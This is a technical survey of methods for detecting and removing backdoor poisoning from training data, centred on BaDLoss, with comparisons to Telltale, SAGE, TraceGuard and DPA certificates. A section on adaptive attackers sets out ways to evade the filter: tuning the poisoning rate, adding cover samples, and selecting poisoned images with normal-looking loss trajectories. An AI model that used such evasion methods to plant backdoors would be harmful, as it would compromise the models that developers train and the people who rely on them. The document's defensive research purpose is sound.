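Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no filter can avoid assumptions about the attack altogether. Without some information about the clean data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature.

Suppose 1% of the images in a dataset contain a tennis ball, and all of those are labelled "dog". People may often photograph dogs with tennis balls, or an attacker may have inserted the pictures so that a tennis ball would make the model answer "dog". The files could be identical in both cases, and a filter that sees only the files would then have to treat them the same way. Removing the pictures discards good data in the first case, while keeping them lets the backdoor through in the second. A more powerful algorithm wouldn't help, because the information that distinguishes the two cases isn't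 in the dataset.

Khaddaj and colleagues respond by explicitly assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, roughly the one with the greatest effect on the model's predictions. They derive a detection method with guarantees that hold when this is true. Alex and colleagues object that models learn some poisoned images more slowly than clean ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a backdoor is always easy to learn. Several simultaneous attacks create another difficulty, since their backdoors can't all be the strongest feature, and a natural feature may be stronger than some of them.

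A defender can use information from outside the dataset, for example by having people check a few hundred images. BaDLoss uses such a set of trusted images, but it still relies on the model learning poisoned images differently from the trusted ones.

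## Filtering by comparing loss histories with trusted examples

A filter that removes the samples with the lowest loss will miss any attack that the model learns slowly. Alex and colleagues plotted the average loss of poisoned and clean images over training for each of their seven CIFAR-10 attacks. The model learned some attacks faster than the clean images and others more slowly. Narcissus images had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss after that. The random-noise attack was harder to learn than clean images at low poisoning rates and easier at high ones.

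BaDLoss (Backdoor Detection via Loss Dynamics) looks for loss trajectories that are far from normal in any direction, using a small trusted set to establish what is normal. It builds on an earlier technique that used loss trajectories to find mislabelled and unusual examples.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, saw similar variety. With an ordinary patch on CIFAR-10, the poisoned loss was always lower than the clean loss. When they made the trigger work on only one class of image, the poisoned loss was often higher, and the two overlapped. In their Narcissus experiment, the poisoned loss stayed above the clean loss throughout, whereas Alex and colleagues saw the two cross. The two teams used different networks and training settings, so a defender can't predict whether the poisoned loss will be higher or lower, even for a known attack. Some newer defences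 still begin by selecting samples with low loss. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) does this to collect a subset of mostly poisoned samples, but acknowledges that no fixed loss threshold separates poisoned from clean data precisely.

### Computing the score

The defender mixes 250 trusted images into the training set and trains a model for 30% of the usual number of epochs, which means 30 epochs on CIFAR-10. After each epoch, the computer runs every image through the model again and records its loss. Image i then has the trajectory

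sᵢ = (loss after epoch 1, loss after epoch 2, …, loss after epoch t)

Several simultaneous attacks make training unstable. In the combined CIFAR-10 run, the average loss jumped at epochs 2 and 21. BaDLoss skips any epoch whose average loss is more than twice the average of the last three epochs it kept. Alex and colleagues report that the remaining noise still weakens the filter. On CIFAR-10, they also turned off the random cropping and flipping they used for the final model. This probably makes the losses steadier, because the model sees the same version of each image every time.

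The distance between two trajectories is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For each image, BaDLoss finds the 50 nearest trusted trajectories g and computes

score(i) = Σ ln(‖sᵢ − g‖ + ε)

where the sum runs over those 50, and ε = 10⁻⁸ keeps the logarithm finite if two trajectories are identical. The defender removes the 40% of images with the highest scores and trains a new model from scratch on the rest.

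Using the nearest 50 trusted images instead of all 250 allows for variety among clean images, since an easy picture of a truck is compared mainly with other easy pictures. Unusual clean images can still score highly, because if only 5% of the trusted images have a similar trajectory, only about 12 of the 50 neighbours will be a good match.

The paper describes the score in three slightly different ways. The formula adds up the logarithms of the distances, the text describes the logarithm of the average distance, and the pseudocode uses the average distance with no logarithm. The last two rank images identically, because taking a logarithm doesn't change their order. The formula can give a different ranking, because one very short distance lowers the total a lot. Suppose image A is at distances 0.1 and 2.0 from two neighbours, and image B is at 0.8 from both. A is more suspicious by average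 distance (1.05 against 0.8), but B is more suspicious by the formula (−0.45 against −1.61). A defender who reimplements BaDLoss can check the released code to see which version it uses.

A toy example with three epochs and two trusted images shows how the score works. Their loss trajectories are (2.0, 1.2, 0.6) and (1.8, 1.0, 0.6), and both count as neighbours.

| Image | Losses | Distances | Average distance | Score by the formula |
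|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.9, 1.1, 0.7 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.17 | −3.51 |
| Poisoned, learned fast | 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.64, 1.37 | 1.51 | 0.81 |
| Poisoned, learned slowly | 2.3, 2.2, 2.0 | 1.75, 1.91 | 1.83 | 1.20 |
| Poisoned, slow then fast | 2.6, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.79, 0.95 | 0.87 | −0.29 |

A filter that flagged the lowest loss after epoch 3 would rank the slowly learned image as the safest of the four. The same filter applied after epoch 2 would not distinguish the slow-then-fast image from the clean one. Every version of the BaDLoss score ranks all three poisoned images above the clean one.

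The score treats fast and slow learning unequally because a loss can't fall below zero. The trajectory of a quickly learned image can be at most 2.41 from the first trusted one, which is that trusted trajectory's distance from all zeros. A slowly learned image has no such limit. Clean images with ambiguous or mistaken labels tend to be learned slowly, so they can score higher than poison that the model learned immediately. This may be one reason BaDLoss has to remove so much data.

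### Which part of the history to use

BaDLoss uses only epochs from the early part of training and weights them equally. *LoSplit*, a loss-based defence for models that learn from graphs (networks of linked items), instead uses the epochs in which the losses diverge most. Telltale, Gao and colleagues' loss-based filter, discards all epochs before the loss levels off. For a patch attack on CIFAR-10, it used only epochs 93 to 120.

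Telltale doesn't need a trusted set. It compresses the late part of each sample's loss history with a neural network, converts the result to frequencies with a Fourier transform, and uses a clustering algorithm that can treat poisoned samples as outliers. It found 99.90% of the patched images and wrongly flagged 0.17% of the clean ones. When Gao and colleagues used the full history instead, detection fell to 90.21% and false alarms rose to 2.13%.

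Telltale's results raise some doubt about using raw loss trajectories, as BaDLoss does. In two-dimensional plots of the raw losses, the poisoned images were scattered among the clean ones. Without the compression and the Fourier transform, Telltale found only 68.50% of the poison and flagged 47.12% of the clean images. But this isn't a direct test of BaDLoss, which measures distances to examples known to be clean, while Telltale groups images without any reference examples. A two-dimensional plot can also hide differences that exist across 30 or more epochs.

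Telltale discards far less clean data than BaDLoss, but Gao and colleagues tested it against only one attack at a time. Its clustering algorithm doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance, which might help against several simultaneous attacks.

### Results with 40% of the data removed

Alex and colleagues tuned BaDLoss on CIFAR-10 and kept the same settings for the other datasets. The table shows the ASR (in per cent) of each attack in the combined datasets before and after filtering.

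| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 91.58 → 1.71 | 93.22 → 0.13 | 49.66 → 35.56 | 91.20 → 2.45 |
| Single pixel | 34.97 → 0.92 | 93.11 → 0.04 | – | – |
| Random noise | 99.27 → 6.16 | 99.74 → 10.32 | 71.16 → 1.67 | 99.10 → 29.50 |
| Dimples | 96.74 → 4.29 | 100.00 → 0.18 | 95.53 → 3.81 | 92.45 → 0.05 |
| Stripes | 45.36 → 33.52 | 49.36 → 1.75 | 56.51 → 53.18 | 68.10 → 46.00 |
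| Narcissus | 99.93 → 7.81 | – | – | – |
| Frequency | 99.98 → 1.44 | 100.00 → 49.32 | 91.18 → 1.62 | 92.00 → 0.05 |
| Average ASR | 81.12 → 7.98 | 89.24 → 10.29 | 72.81 → 19.17 | 88.57 → 15.61 |
| Clean accuracy | 91.76 → 88.43 | 97.09 → 94.75 | 90.85 → 85.58 | 57.99 → 54.49 |

The average ASR fell sharply on all four datasets, while clean accuracy fell by between two and just over five points. Accuracy on ImageNet is low mostly because Alex and colleagues trained for only 50 epochs to save computing time.

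Several attacks still work, which the averages don't show. The stripes kept most of their effect on three of the four datasets. Alex and colleagues don't explain this, but the striped images may have normal loss trajectories because their labels are correct. Correct labels aren't enough to hide an attack, though, since Narcissus also uses them and its ASR fell to 7.81%. Some of the remaining ASR may also be ordinary error. The researchers tested with double-strength stripes and don't report how often a model with no backdoor would give the target answer on them.

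On GTSRB, the frequency attack still worked about half the time. BaDLoss removed 95.1% of the poisoned images, along with roughly a third of the clean ones. The poisoned images it missed equal about 0.5% of the original dataset, or half the number the frequency attack started with. If most of them carried the frequency trigger, that would explain why the attack still worked.

Imagenette is the only dataset on which the checkerboard attack survived. Alex and colleagues suspect that loss trajectories vary more in such a small dataset, and they warn that BaDLoss may not suit small datasets. BaDLoss also has a smaller advantage over other filters on Imagenette. Cognitive Distillation came within six points of BaDLoss while removing only 15% of the images, and its clean accuracy was higher.

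The headline figure for CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The main results give 6.16% for the noise attack, but two other tables in the paper give 29.69% for what appears to be the same setting. Using the higher figure raises the average from 7.98% to 11.35%. Almost all the other numbers for that setting are identical, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

It is also unclear whether any of the attacks shared a target label. In a 2024 preprint, Alex and colleagues wrote that the attacks all had different targets. The published version describes random targets with repeats allowed, but reports the same averages for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. If the preprint is right, two attacks on the same class can't be why the older filters did worse on the combined datasets.

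### One attack at a time, and other networks

With BaDLoss, single attacks had an average success rate (ASR) of 4.02% on CIFAR-10 and 13.05% on Imagenette, but 32.70% on GTSRB, much worse than the 9.72% with Neural Cleanse. On GTSRB, the noise attack still worked on 67.26% of test images, and the stripe attack worked on 60.70%, slightly more than with no defence. When all six attacks were present, the noise attack's ASR was 10.32% and the stripe attack's was 1.75%.

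It is odd for a filter to do better against six attacks than against one, and Alex and colleagues don't explain it. The other attacks may have changed how the model learned these two triggers, or the difference may be due to chance. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 also varied unexpectedly, averaging 85.05% with one attack and reaching 88.43% with seven, although the filter kept 60% of the images in both cases.

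Results also changed with the network. On the combined CIFAR-10 dataset, the noise attack's ASR after filtering was 3.26% with ResNet-18, 77.53% with ResNet-34 and 29.69% with ResNet-50. These networks differ mainly in depth, but the ASR didn't rise or fall steadily with it. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that results can vary a lot between runs, so a defender shouldn't rely on the exact ASR for any single attack. The drop in average ASR is more reliable, since it appeared with all six networks they tried.

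### Compute and memory

BaDLoss needs little memory. Over 15 epochs on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, it stores 18 million losses, or 72 megabytes at four bytes each. Comparing every image with the 250 trusted ones takes 300 million distance calculations, which is little computation compared with training.

Most of the added computation comes from the extra training. For CIFAR-10, the detection phase takes 30 epochs. In the pseudocode, the model also processes every image once after each epoch to record its loss. Alex and colleagues estimate that such a pass takes about a third as much computation as a training epoch, so 30 passes add the equivalent of ten epochs. The final model then trains for 100 epochs on 60% of the data, equivalent to 60 epochs on the full dataset. The total is about 100 epochs, the same as training once on the full dataset with no defence. Neural Cleanse needed about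 200 epochs of computation on the ten-class datasets and 860 on GTSRB, before any retraining.

Alex and colleagues expect that BaDLoss could handle even LAION-5B, because it adds only a few bytes per image. Storage may not be the main problem. Developers often train models on image-caption pairs with contrastive learning, which teaches a model to bring matching items together and push others apart. In their preprint, Alex and colleagues cite evidence that clean and poisoned samples behave much more alike in self-supervised contrastive learning, and warn that BaDLoss would probably work far worse there. The limitations section of the published paper doesn't mention this. BaDLoss would also be difficult to apply to large language models, which are often trained on most of their pretraining text only once, leaving a single loss per document instead of a trajectory.

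### Is the trusted set clean?

Alex and colleagues assume that people can produce or check 250 clean images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the trusted set covers at most a quarter of them, and BaDLoss has to compare most images with trusted images from other classes.

Checking images by eye may not make them trustworthy, though. *SAGE* cites a study in which 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks and missed more than 86% of the clean-label poison. In the combined CIFAR-10 dataset, about 1.05% of the images carry clean-label poison. Suppose a defender draws 250 images at random, and the inspectors catch every wrong label but miss 86% of the clean-label poison. The trusted set would then contain about two poisoned images on average, and would have about a 90% chance of containing at least one.

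The same study found that five defences with trusted sets broke down when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One of them did worse than random guessing after a single poisoned image entered a set of 100. No one has published a test of this kind for BaDLoss, but its use of 50 neighbours should give it some protection. For a poisoned image whose trusted neighbours are all 1.5 away, replacing two of them with images that carry the same trigger and are 0.1 away lowers the average distance to 1.44. With the logarithms in the formula, the equivalent figure is 1.35. Either change would let through only poisoned images that were already close to the threshold. A defender can lower the risk further by taking trusted images from a source that outsiders can't reach, as long as the images are similar to the rest of the data.

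Defenders who find poisoned images by inspection could also use them to detect others. SAGE compares each training image with verified examples of both clean and poisoned data. In every CIFAR-10 test with targeted clean-label attacks, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded less than 2% of the training data. BaDLoss can do nothing with a known poisoned image except leave it out of the trusted set. If the data contained several attacks, however, a defender using SAGE would probably need verified examples from each.

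A newer method, from *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), also uses trusted images, 30 per class, but removes much less data. It approximates each training image's internal features with a weighted mix of the features of trusted images from its class. It then subtracts this approximation from the actual features and looks for a shift that many of the remainders share. On each of three datasets, the method found more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and flagged less than 2% of the clean ones, averaged over the attacks tested.

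These figures may not hold for several attacks, because Yang and colleagues assume a single target class. They find it by comparing each class with the median, as Neural Cleanse does, and that test failed when many classes were attacked. Their comparison covers eight detectors but not BaDLoss.

### An attacker who imitates clean images

An adaptive attacker would try to give poisoned images the same loss trajectories as clean ones. Alex and colleagues describe how the attacker could choose a trigger, train a model on data that contains it, measure how far the poisoned trajectories are from the clean ones, change the trigger to reduce the distance, and repeat. The attacker could also add a penalty for unusual losses to an existing method that optimises poisoned images on a substitute model.

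Alex and colleagues didn't run either attack. They argue that the repeated training would make such an attack "practically meaningless for any viable commercial application" and leave simpler versions to future work.

The argument that repeated attempts would take an attacker too much compute is weak for small datasets. BaDLoss uses only the first 30% of training, so twenty attempts would take about as much compute as six full training runs. Anyone who can train a CIFAR-10 model can probably manage that. For a dataset as large as ImageNet, the attacker could practise on a sample, although the results might not carry over to the full dataset.

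An attacker may be able to evade BaDLoss by adjusting the poisoning rate, without optimising the trigger. Since the noise attack is harder to learn than clean images at low poisoning rates and easier at high ones, its average loss should be close to normal at some rate in between. The attacker could search for that rate by repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range. Each trial halves the range, so five would narrow it to about 3% of its original width. Alex and colleagues acknowledge that BaDLoss may struggle if an attacker chooses the rate this way.

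In the combined CIFAR-10 run, however, BaDLoss cut the checkerboard attack's success rate to 1.71%, even though the average loss of its poisoned images stayed fairly close to that of clean images. The individual loss trajectories must have differed from clean ones in ways the average didn't show.

An attacker can also add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. Making them requires no training. They make the trigger a less reliable clue to the attacker's label, so the model should learn the poisoned images more slowly. Gao and colleagues tested a single-class backdoor that used cover samples, and its losses overlapped with clean ones much more than those of the ordinary patch did.

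Gao and colleagues also tested an existing attack that combines cover samples with fragments of a trigger. It had evaded four other filters, including Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering. With 150 poisoned images and 150 cover samples in CIFAR-10, it reached an ASR of 73.80%. Telltale still caught 95.33% of the poisoned images, so cover samples don't defeat every filter based on loss. But this attack is designed to hide poison in a model's internal features, and one designed to hide it in the losses might evade Telltale more often.

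The attacker could also select poisoned images instead of designing them. They might make 2,000, train a model once for 30 epochs, and submit only the 200 with the most normal trajectories. Any that score below the 40% of images that BaDLoss removes would stay in the training set, and a few can be enough for the attack to work. In the earlier experiments with ten triggers, one trigger worked about 90% of the time with ten poisoned images. Removing the other 1,800 images would change the trajectories, so the attacker might have to repeat the selection.

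BaDLoss may be hard to evade because loss trajectories depend on the defender's network and training settings, which the attacker doesn't know, and on poison from other attackers, which an independent attacker can't predict. Poison that looks normal in the attacker's own tests may therefore look unusual to the defender. The same sensitivity can also help an attacker by chance, as when the noise attack survived on ResNet-34 although nobody had designed it to evade the filter.

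Other detectors have needed changes to handle adaptive attackers. *TED-LaST* (2025) strengthens a detector that tracks how an input's internal representation changes from layer to layer, because attacks that distort those representations could evade the original. Apparently, no one has published an attack designed against BaDLoss or independently replicated its results. Cover samples would be a good first test of BaDLoss because they take an attacker almost no effort to add.

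## Deciding how much data to remove

BaDLoss ranks images by how far their loss trajectories are from those of trusted images, but the defender must choose how many of the top-ranked images to delete. Alex and colleagues tried eight thresholds on the combined CIFAR-10 and GTSRB datasets, training a new model after each round of deletion. All figures are in per cent.

| Data removed | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | CIFAR-10 average ASR | GTSRB clean accuracy | GTSRB average ASR |
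|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.76 | 81.12 | 97.09 | 89.24 |
| 5 | 91.59 | 82.15 | 97.55 | 76.44 |
| 10 | 91.33 | 82.24 | 96.84 | 48.16 |
| 20 | 90.95 | 60.24 | 97.59 | 35.94 |
| 30 | 89.88 | 33.25 | 96.06 | 24.47 |
| 40 | 88.43 | 11.35 | 94.75 | 10.53 |
| 50 | 85.75 | 6.39 | 91.45 | 4.96 |
| 60 | 81.69 | 7.25 | 89.49 | 0.91 |
| 70 | 80.30 | 5.75 | 87.95 | 1.30 |

The CIFAR-10 figure at 40% is 11.35% instead of the headline 7.98% because of the two conflicting results for the noise attack.

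Removing the most suspicious 10% of CIFAR-10 didn't lower the average attack success rate (ASR), apparently because those 5,000 images included too little of the poison. Each further 10% removed, up to 40%, cut the ASR by 22 to 27 points. Going from 40% to 50% cut it by only five more points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.7 points.

The averages fall fairly smoothly, but an individual attack's ASR often drops sharply from one threshold to the next. On CIFAR-10, the checkerboard attack's ASR was 86% after removing 20% of the data, 41% after 30%, and under 2% after 40%. The next table gives the smallest threshold tested at which each attack's ASR fell below 10% and stayed there.

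| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard patch | 40% | 10% |
| Single pixel | 20% | 10% |
| Random noise | 50% | 60% |
| Dimples | 40% | 40% |
| Stripes | None | 40% |
| Narcissus | 40% | – |
| Frequency | 20% | 50% |

### Choosing without seeing the attacks

Alex and colleagues ran the CIFAR-10 sweep first and chose to remove 40% of the data based on its results. A defender who doesn't know the triggers would have only the clean accuracy figures, which don't show where the attacks stop working. On GTSRB, clean accuracy rose slightly when removal increased from 10% to 20%. Removing 40% was also too little to stop the frequency attack on GTSRB, whose trigger still worked on 49% of test images at that level but on only 3% when 50% was removed.

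Alex and colleagues suggest setting a target for clean accuracy and adjusting the amount of data removed to meet it. This limits the damage from filtering but doesn't show whether the attacks are gone. A defender willing to lose two points of clean accuracy would stop at 30% removal on both datasets, unknowingly leaving an average ASR of 33% on CIFAR-10 and 24% on GTSRB.

### Comparing filters at similar removal

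Three of the older filters removed 15% of the data, so the fairest comparison is with BaDLoss when it removes 10% and 20%. These are the average attack success rates (ASRs) after filtering.

| Filter | Data removed | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaDLoss | 10% | 82.24 | 48.16 |
| Spectral Signatures | 15% | 46.36 | 80.79 |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning (modified) | 15% | 63.87 | 86.20 |
| Cognitive Distillation (modified) | 15% | 67.15 | 81.73 |
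| BaDLoss | 20% | 60.24 | 35.94 |

On CIFAR-10, Spectral Signatures did better after removing 15% of the data than BaDLoss did after removing 20%, with almost the same clean accuracy. BaDLoss overtook it only at 30%, so much of BaDLoss's advantage on this dataset may come from removing more data. On GTSRB, BaDLoss did better after removing 5% than any of the other three defenses did after removing 15%, so its ranking of examples is clearly better there.

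Alex and colleagues didn't run the older filters at 40%, so it is unclear how far they would have caught up. If the poisoned images that Spectral Signatures missed on CIFAR-10 score no higher than clean ones, removing more data would remove poisoned and clean images at the same rate and help little.

### The clean data that goes with the poison

Alex and colleagues put the total poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 at about 8%, or 4,000 of 50,000 images. Removing 40% takes out 20,000. Even if those include every poisoned image, the other 16,000 are clean, which is about 35% of all the clean data. More generally, if a fraction p of the dataset is poisoned and the filter removes a fraction r, catching a fraction q of the poison, the share of clean data lost is

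(r − qp) / (1 − p)

On GTSRB, this causes the loss of about a third mentioned earlier. A fixed threshold is most wasteful when poison is rare. On ImageNet, where 0.28% of the images are poisoned, removing 40% discards at least 140 clean images for each poisoned one.

Rare classes lose the largest share of their clean images. Alex and colleagues compared the smallest tenth of GTSRB's classes, which average 140 images, with the largest tenth, which average 1,298. BaDLoss rejected 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest classes and 25.5% in the largest. That leaves about 67 images in a typical small class and 967 in a large one, so the large classes grow from about nine times the size of the small ones to more than 14 times.

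The researchers suspect that loss trajectories are more erratic in classes with few examples. The trusted set may add to the problem, since its 250 images are spread over 43 classes, an average of fewer than six per class. The researchers suggest including a minimum number of trusted images from each class but didn't test this.

Overall accuracy can hide the harm. If a class makes up 1% of the test images and the model's accuracy on it falls by 50 points, overall accuracy falls by half a point. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) measured a similar effect in the repair of trained models. In one GTSRB test, fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 0.47 points averaged over images and 0.76 points averaged over classes. The loss was 1.64 on a measure designed to detect damage concentrated in part of the clean data. A defender should therefore check the accuracy of each class before choosing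 a threshold.

### Letting the data set the threshold

Some filters use the data itself to decide how much to remove. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes one for image-text data. The filter uses pre-trained encoders to make six measurements of each sample, such as how often a phrase in its caption recurs and whether similar pictures have similar captions. It combines these measurements into five rankings and counts how many place each sample in the top 10%.

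TraceGuard then considers removing different fractions p from the top of one ranking. For each, the contrast c is the average count among the samples it would remove minus the average among the rest. It picks the fraction with the highest value of

p × (c − 2)

Suppose the top 5% has a contrast of 4.2, the top 10% has 3.9 and the top 20% has 2.25. Their values are 0.11, 0.19 and 0.05, so the filter starts with the top 10%, which has the highest value. It can then adjust the set, for example by finding uncommon phrases that many of the set's members share.

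Across 19 attacks tested separately, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poison and 5.4% of the clean data. On five of them, a fixed threshold of 5% left an ASR between 59% and 100%, while the adaptive threshold left at most 3.2%. The choice of samples also mattered. For an attack called BadCLIP++, removing the same number of samples at random left the ASR at 89%, the same as removing nothing, while TraceGuard lowered it to 4%.

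The method also deleted 5% to 10% of the data in unpoisoned datasets from a single source and 20% of the data in one that mixed sources, so a defender can't use the amount removed to estimate how much data is poisoned. It missed the BadCLIP++ poison at every rate tested below 5%, and most of the attacks in the earlier worked budget are below that rate.

Li, Xiao and colleagues report that TraceGuard recovers only part of the poison when several attacks are present. A likely reason is that it selects only one suspicious set. It is designed not to merge sets linked by different patterns, because merging could add unrelated clean samples.

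An attack can survive if a defense misses even a small part of the poison. TraceGuard caught 91% of the poison from the ToxicTextCLIP attack, but removing only the samples it caught still left the attack success rate (ASR) at 79%. Removing all the poison lowered the ASR to 1.55%.

### Removing less with better references

Two papers from October 2026 describe filters that remove far less than BaDLoss. *SAGE* needs only 22 verified examples on CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. Its feature extractor learns from CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to place images of the same class close together. For each training image i, it computes

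score(i) = Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j)) gⱼ / Σ exp(τ · sim(i, j))

where both sums run over the verified examples j, sim is the cosine similarity between the features of two images, and gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned example and 0 for a clean one. The number τ controls how much the closest examples dominate. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5, so the defender doesn't set a removal fraction.

In the tests with targeted clean-label attacks mentioned earlier, SAGE left an ASR of at most 5%. In one of these tests, EPIC, a filter that looks for isolated images during training, reached the same 5% ASR but removed about 20,200 images, while SAGE removed about 900. SAGE was less effective against clean-label backdoors, leaving an ASR of 13% for Narcissus and between 27% and 46% for three attacks that choose which images to poison.

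SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 images when its clean examples covered the classes evenly, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they were a random sample. This gives some support to balancing BaDLoss's trusted set, though the two methods use their trusted images differently.

SAGE was tested against one attack at a time. With several attacks, finding verified examples of poison could take more work than the small number needed suggests. If 1% of the images carry a given attack, a defender has to inspect about 200 at random to find two. If inspectors miss 86% of the poison, as in the study of professional annotators mentioned earlier, they have to inspect about 1,400. For an attack like Narcissus, with 25 poisoned images in 50,000, even inspectors who miss nothing would have to inspect about 4,000.

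The other paper, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026), studies FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor by changing labels while leaving the images unchanged. The attacker trains a model on data that contains the trigger and records how its parameters change. They then choose wrong labels for ordinary images so that training on them changes a new model's parameters in a similar way. Changing 1,500 of CIFAR-10's labels, or 3%, made the model classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer.

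Dey and Islam check the labels with DINOv2, an image encoder that someone else has trained without labels. They average the features of all images that carry each label, drop the 20% furthest from the average, and average again. An image is suspicious if it lies closer to another class's average than to that of its own label:

score(i) = (highest similarity to any class average) − (similarity to the average of its own label)

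This audit was compared with SPECTRE, a filter that builds on Spectral Signatures with more robust statistics. The figures are averages over three training runs, and the attack success rate (ASR) is measured only on test images from the first class in each pair.

| Attack and defence | Images removed | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.47% | 99.73% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 90.94% | 0.97% |
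| Truck to deer, label audit | 2,981 | 92.23% | 0.20% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.33% | 94.67% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 | 89.12% | 51.30% |
| Dog to cat, label audit | 2,728 | 91.88% | 24.30% |

To catch 90% of the wrong labels in the truck attack, the audit would have to discard 69 clean images, while SPECTRE would have to discard 8,555. SPECTRE uses features from a model that has already learned to fit the poisoned labels. The audit's features come from DINOv2 and don't depend on those labels. They may be less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures, because DINOv2 learned from web images that resemble CIFAR-10.

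Dey and Islam also tested each attack separately. Their score doesn't depend on there being a single target class, so it might work against several label-changing attacks at once. It would probably miss clean-label attacks, the only kind SAGE has been tested on.

Dey and Islam's results also suggest that finding more poison doesn't always make the model safer. In the dog attack, a standard method for finding label errors ranked a random poisoned image above a random clean one slightly more often than the audit did (95.9% against 95.1%). But when each removed the same number of images, the ASR was 67% after the standard method and 26% after the audit. In another test, against an attacker who knew the audit, one filter caught 45% of the wrong labels and another caught 28%, but the ASRs differed by only two percentage points. They conclude that removal eventually stops helping, and suggest trying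 relabelling, down-weighting and more robust loss functions instead, though they didn't test any of these.

### Keeping suspicious samples

In down-weighting, the defender keeps every sample but counts suspicious ones less during training. The objective becomes

minimise Σ wᵢ × (loss on sample i)

with each weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. Removal is the special case in which every weight is either 0 or 1. A rare clean image with a weight of 0.2 still contributes something, but so does a poisoned one. Since some triggers work with ten poisoned images, 500 poisoned images at a weight of 0.1 may still be enough.

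Weighting depends on the same kind of evidence as filtering. Many methods give less weight to samples with a high loss. This makes sense for accidental label errors, but samples with quickly learned triggers have a low loss and so keep their full weight. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) concludes that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label and stealthy backdoors.

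Causal Backdoor Defense, which lost much clean accuracy in the earlier comparison, also uses a weighted loss. Alex and colleagues weakened the weighting to try to recover some of that accuracy, but found no setting with a satisfactory balance.

Relabelling is meant to make a poisoned sample useful again. An image of a frog with a patch and the label "truck" is harmful mainly because of the label. If the label is corrected to "frog", the image teaches the model to ignore the patch. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) does this through semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains partly on unlabelled images and assigns them labels itself. The method brought the ASR of most attacks below 1% even when half the data was poisoned.

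Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić (2025), in *Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense*, avoid dividing the data into clean and suspicious parts. Their method, VIBE, treats every label as possibly wrong and estimates the true class l of each image x from its given label y. It weighs the classes by

p(l | x) × p(y | l, x)

The first factor is how much the image looks like class l. The second is how likely an image of that class is to get the label this image has. Suppose the model gives the patched picture a 90% chance of being a frog and a 5% chance of being a truck. If it estimates that such frogs get the label "truck" 30% of the time and real trucks get it 95% of the time, the products are 0.27 and 0.048, so "frog" scores higher. If the estimate for frogs is only 1%, the frog product falls to 0.009 and "truck" scores higher.

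VIBE adjusts these estimates so that the class totals stay plausible, trains the model on the resulting labels, and repeats. It starts with features that a network learned from the images alone, so wrong labels can't affect them initially. Sabolić and colleagues tested VIBE on single attacks and on a dataset with several attacks, and report that it outperformed earlier defences in every case.

Relabelling can't repair a clean-label attack, because the poisoned images already have the right labels, so VIBE removes images instead. Before training, it groups images with similar features, finds the group furthest from the others, and deletes it if the distance exceeds a set threshold. It deletes at most one group, so if two clean-label attacks formed separate groups, at least one would stay in the training data.

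## Certificates based on the number of poisoned samples

Any filter may miss some poison, so a defender may also want a certificate, which is a proof that a prediction would stay the same under any attack up to a stated size. Most of the certificates below depend only on the number of poisoned samples, so they hold regardless of which triggers the attackers used or whether the attackers knew of each other.

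### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, describe a method, DPA for short, that works in three steps:

1. Compute a number from each training sample, such as the sum of its pixel values, and divide it by k. The remainder decides which of k groups the sample joins. (A function that turns a sample into a number like this is a hash.)
2. Train a separate model on each group.
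3. Let every model vote on a new picture. The class with the most votes wins, and a tie goes to whichever class comes first in the list of classes.

Each sample's group must depend only on that sample. If the defender assigned samples to groups in rotation, following file order, deleting the first sample would move all the remaining ones to different groups. Training also has to be repeatable, so that an unchanged group always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each group and fix the random seed.

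An inserted or deleted sample then changes one group, and so at most one vote. In the worst case that vote moves from the winning class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, the prediction survives any

(n₁ − n₂) / 2

insertions and deletions, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the defender adds one to n₂ first.

Suppose k is 250, and 150 models vote "frog", 60 vote "truck" and 40 vote for other classes. The certificate is (150 − 60)/2 = 45. After 45 poisoned samples, the vote could be 105 to 105, and "frog" still wins because it comes before "truck" in CIFAR-10's list. If "truck" came first, the certificate would be 44.

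This calculation already assumes that the attacker can put each poisoned sample in whichever group does the most damage, so the hash doesn't have to be secret. If the hash uses a sum of pixel values, the attacker can easily move an image to another group by slightly brightening a pixel.

The proof also applies when the dataset may already contain poison. A certificate of 45 then means that undoing any 45 insertions and deletions would leave the answer unchanged. A defender can compute this by counting the votes on a picture as it arrives, even if the picture carries a trigger the defender doesn't know about. The trigger might still fool models trained on clean data, so *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) says that voting protects against backdoors only on the assumption that the trigger would fail without poisoned training data.

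### Counting several channels together

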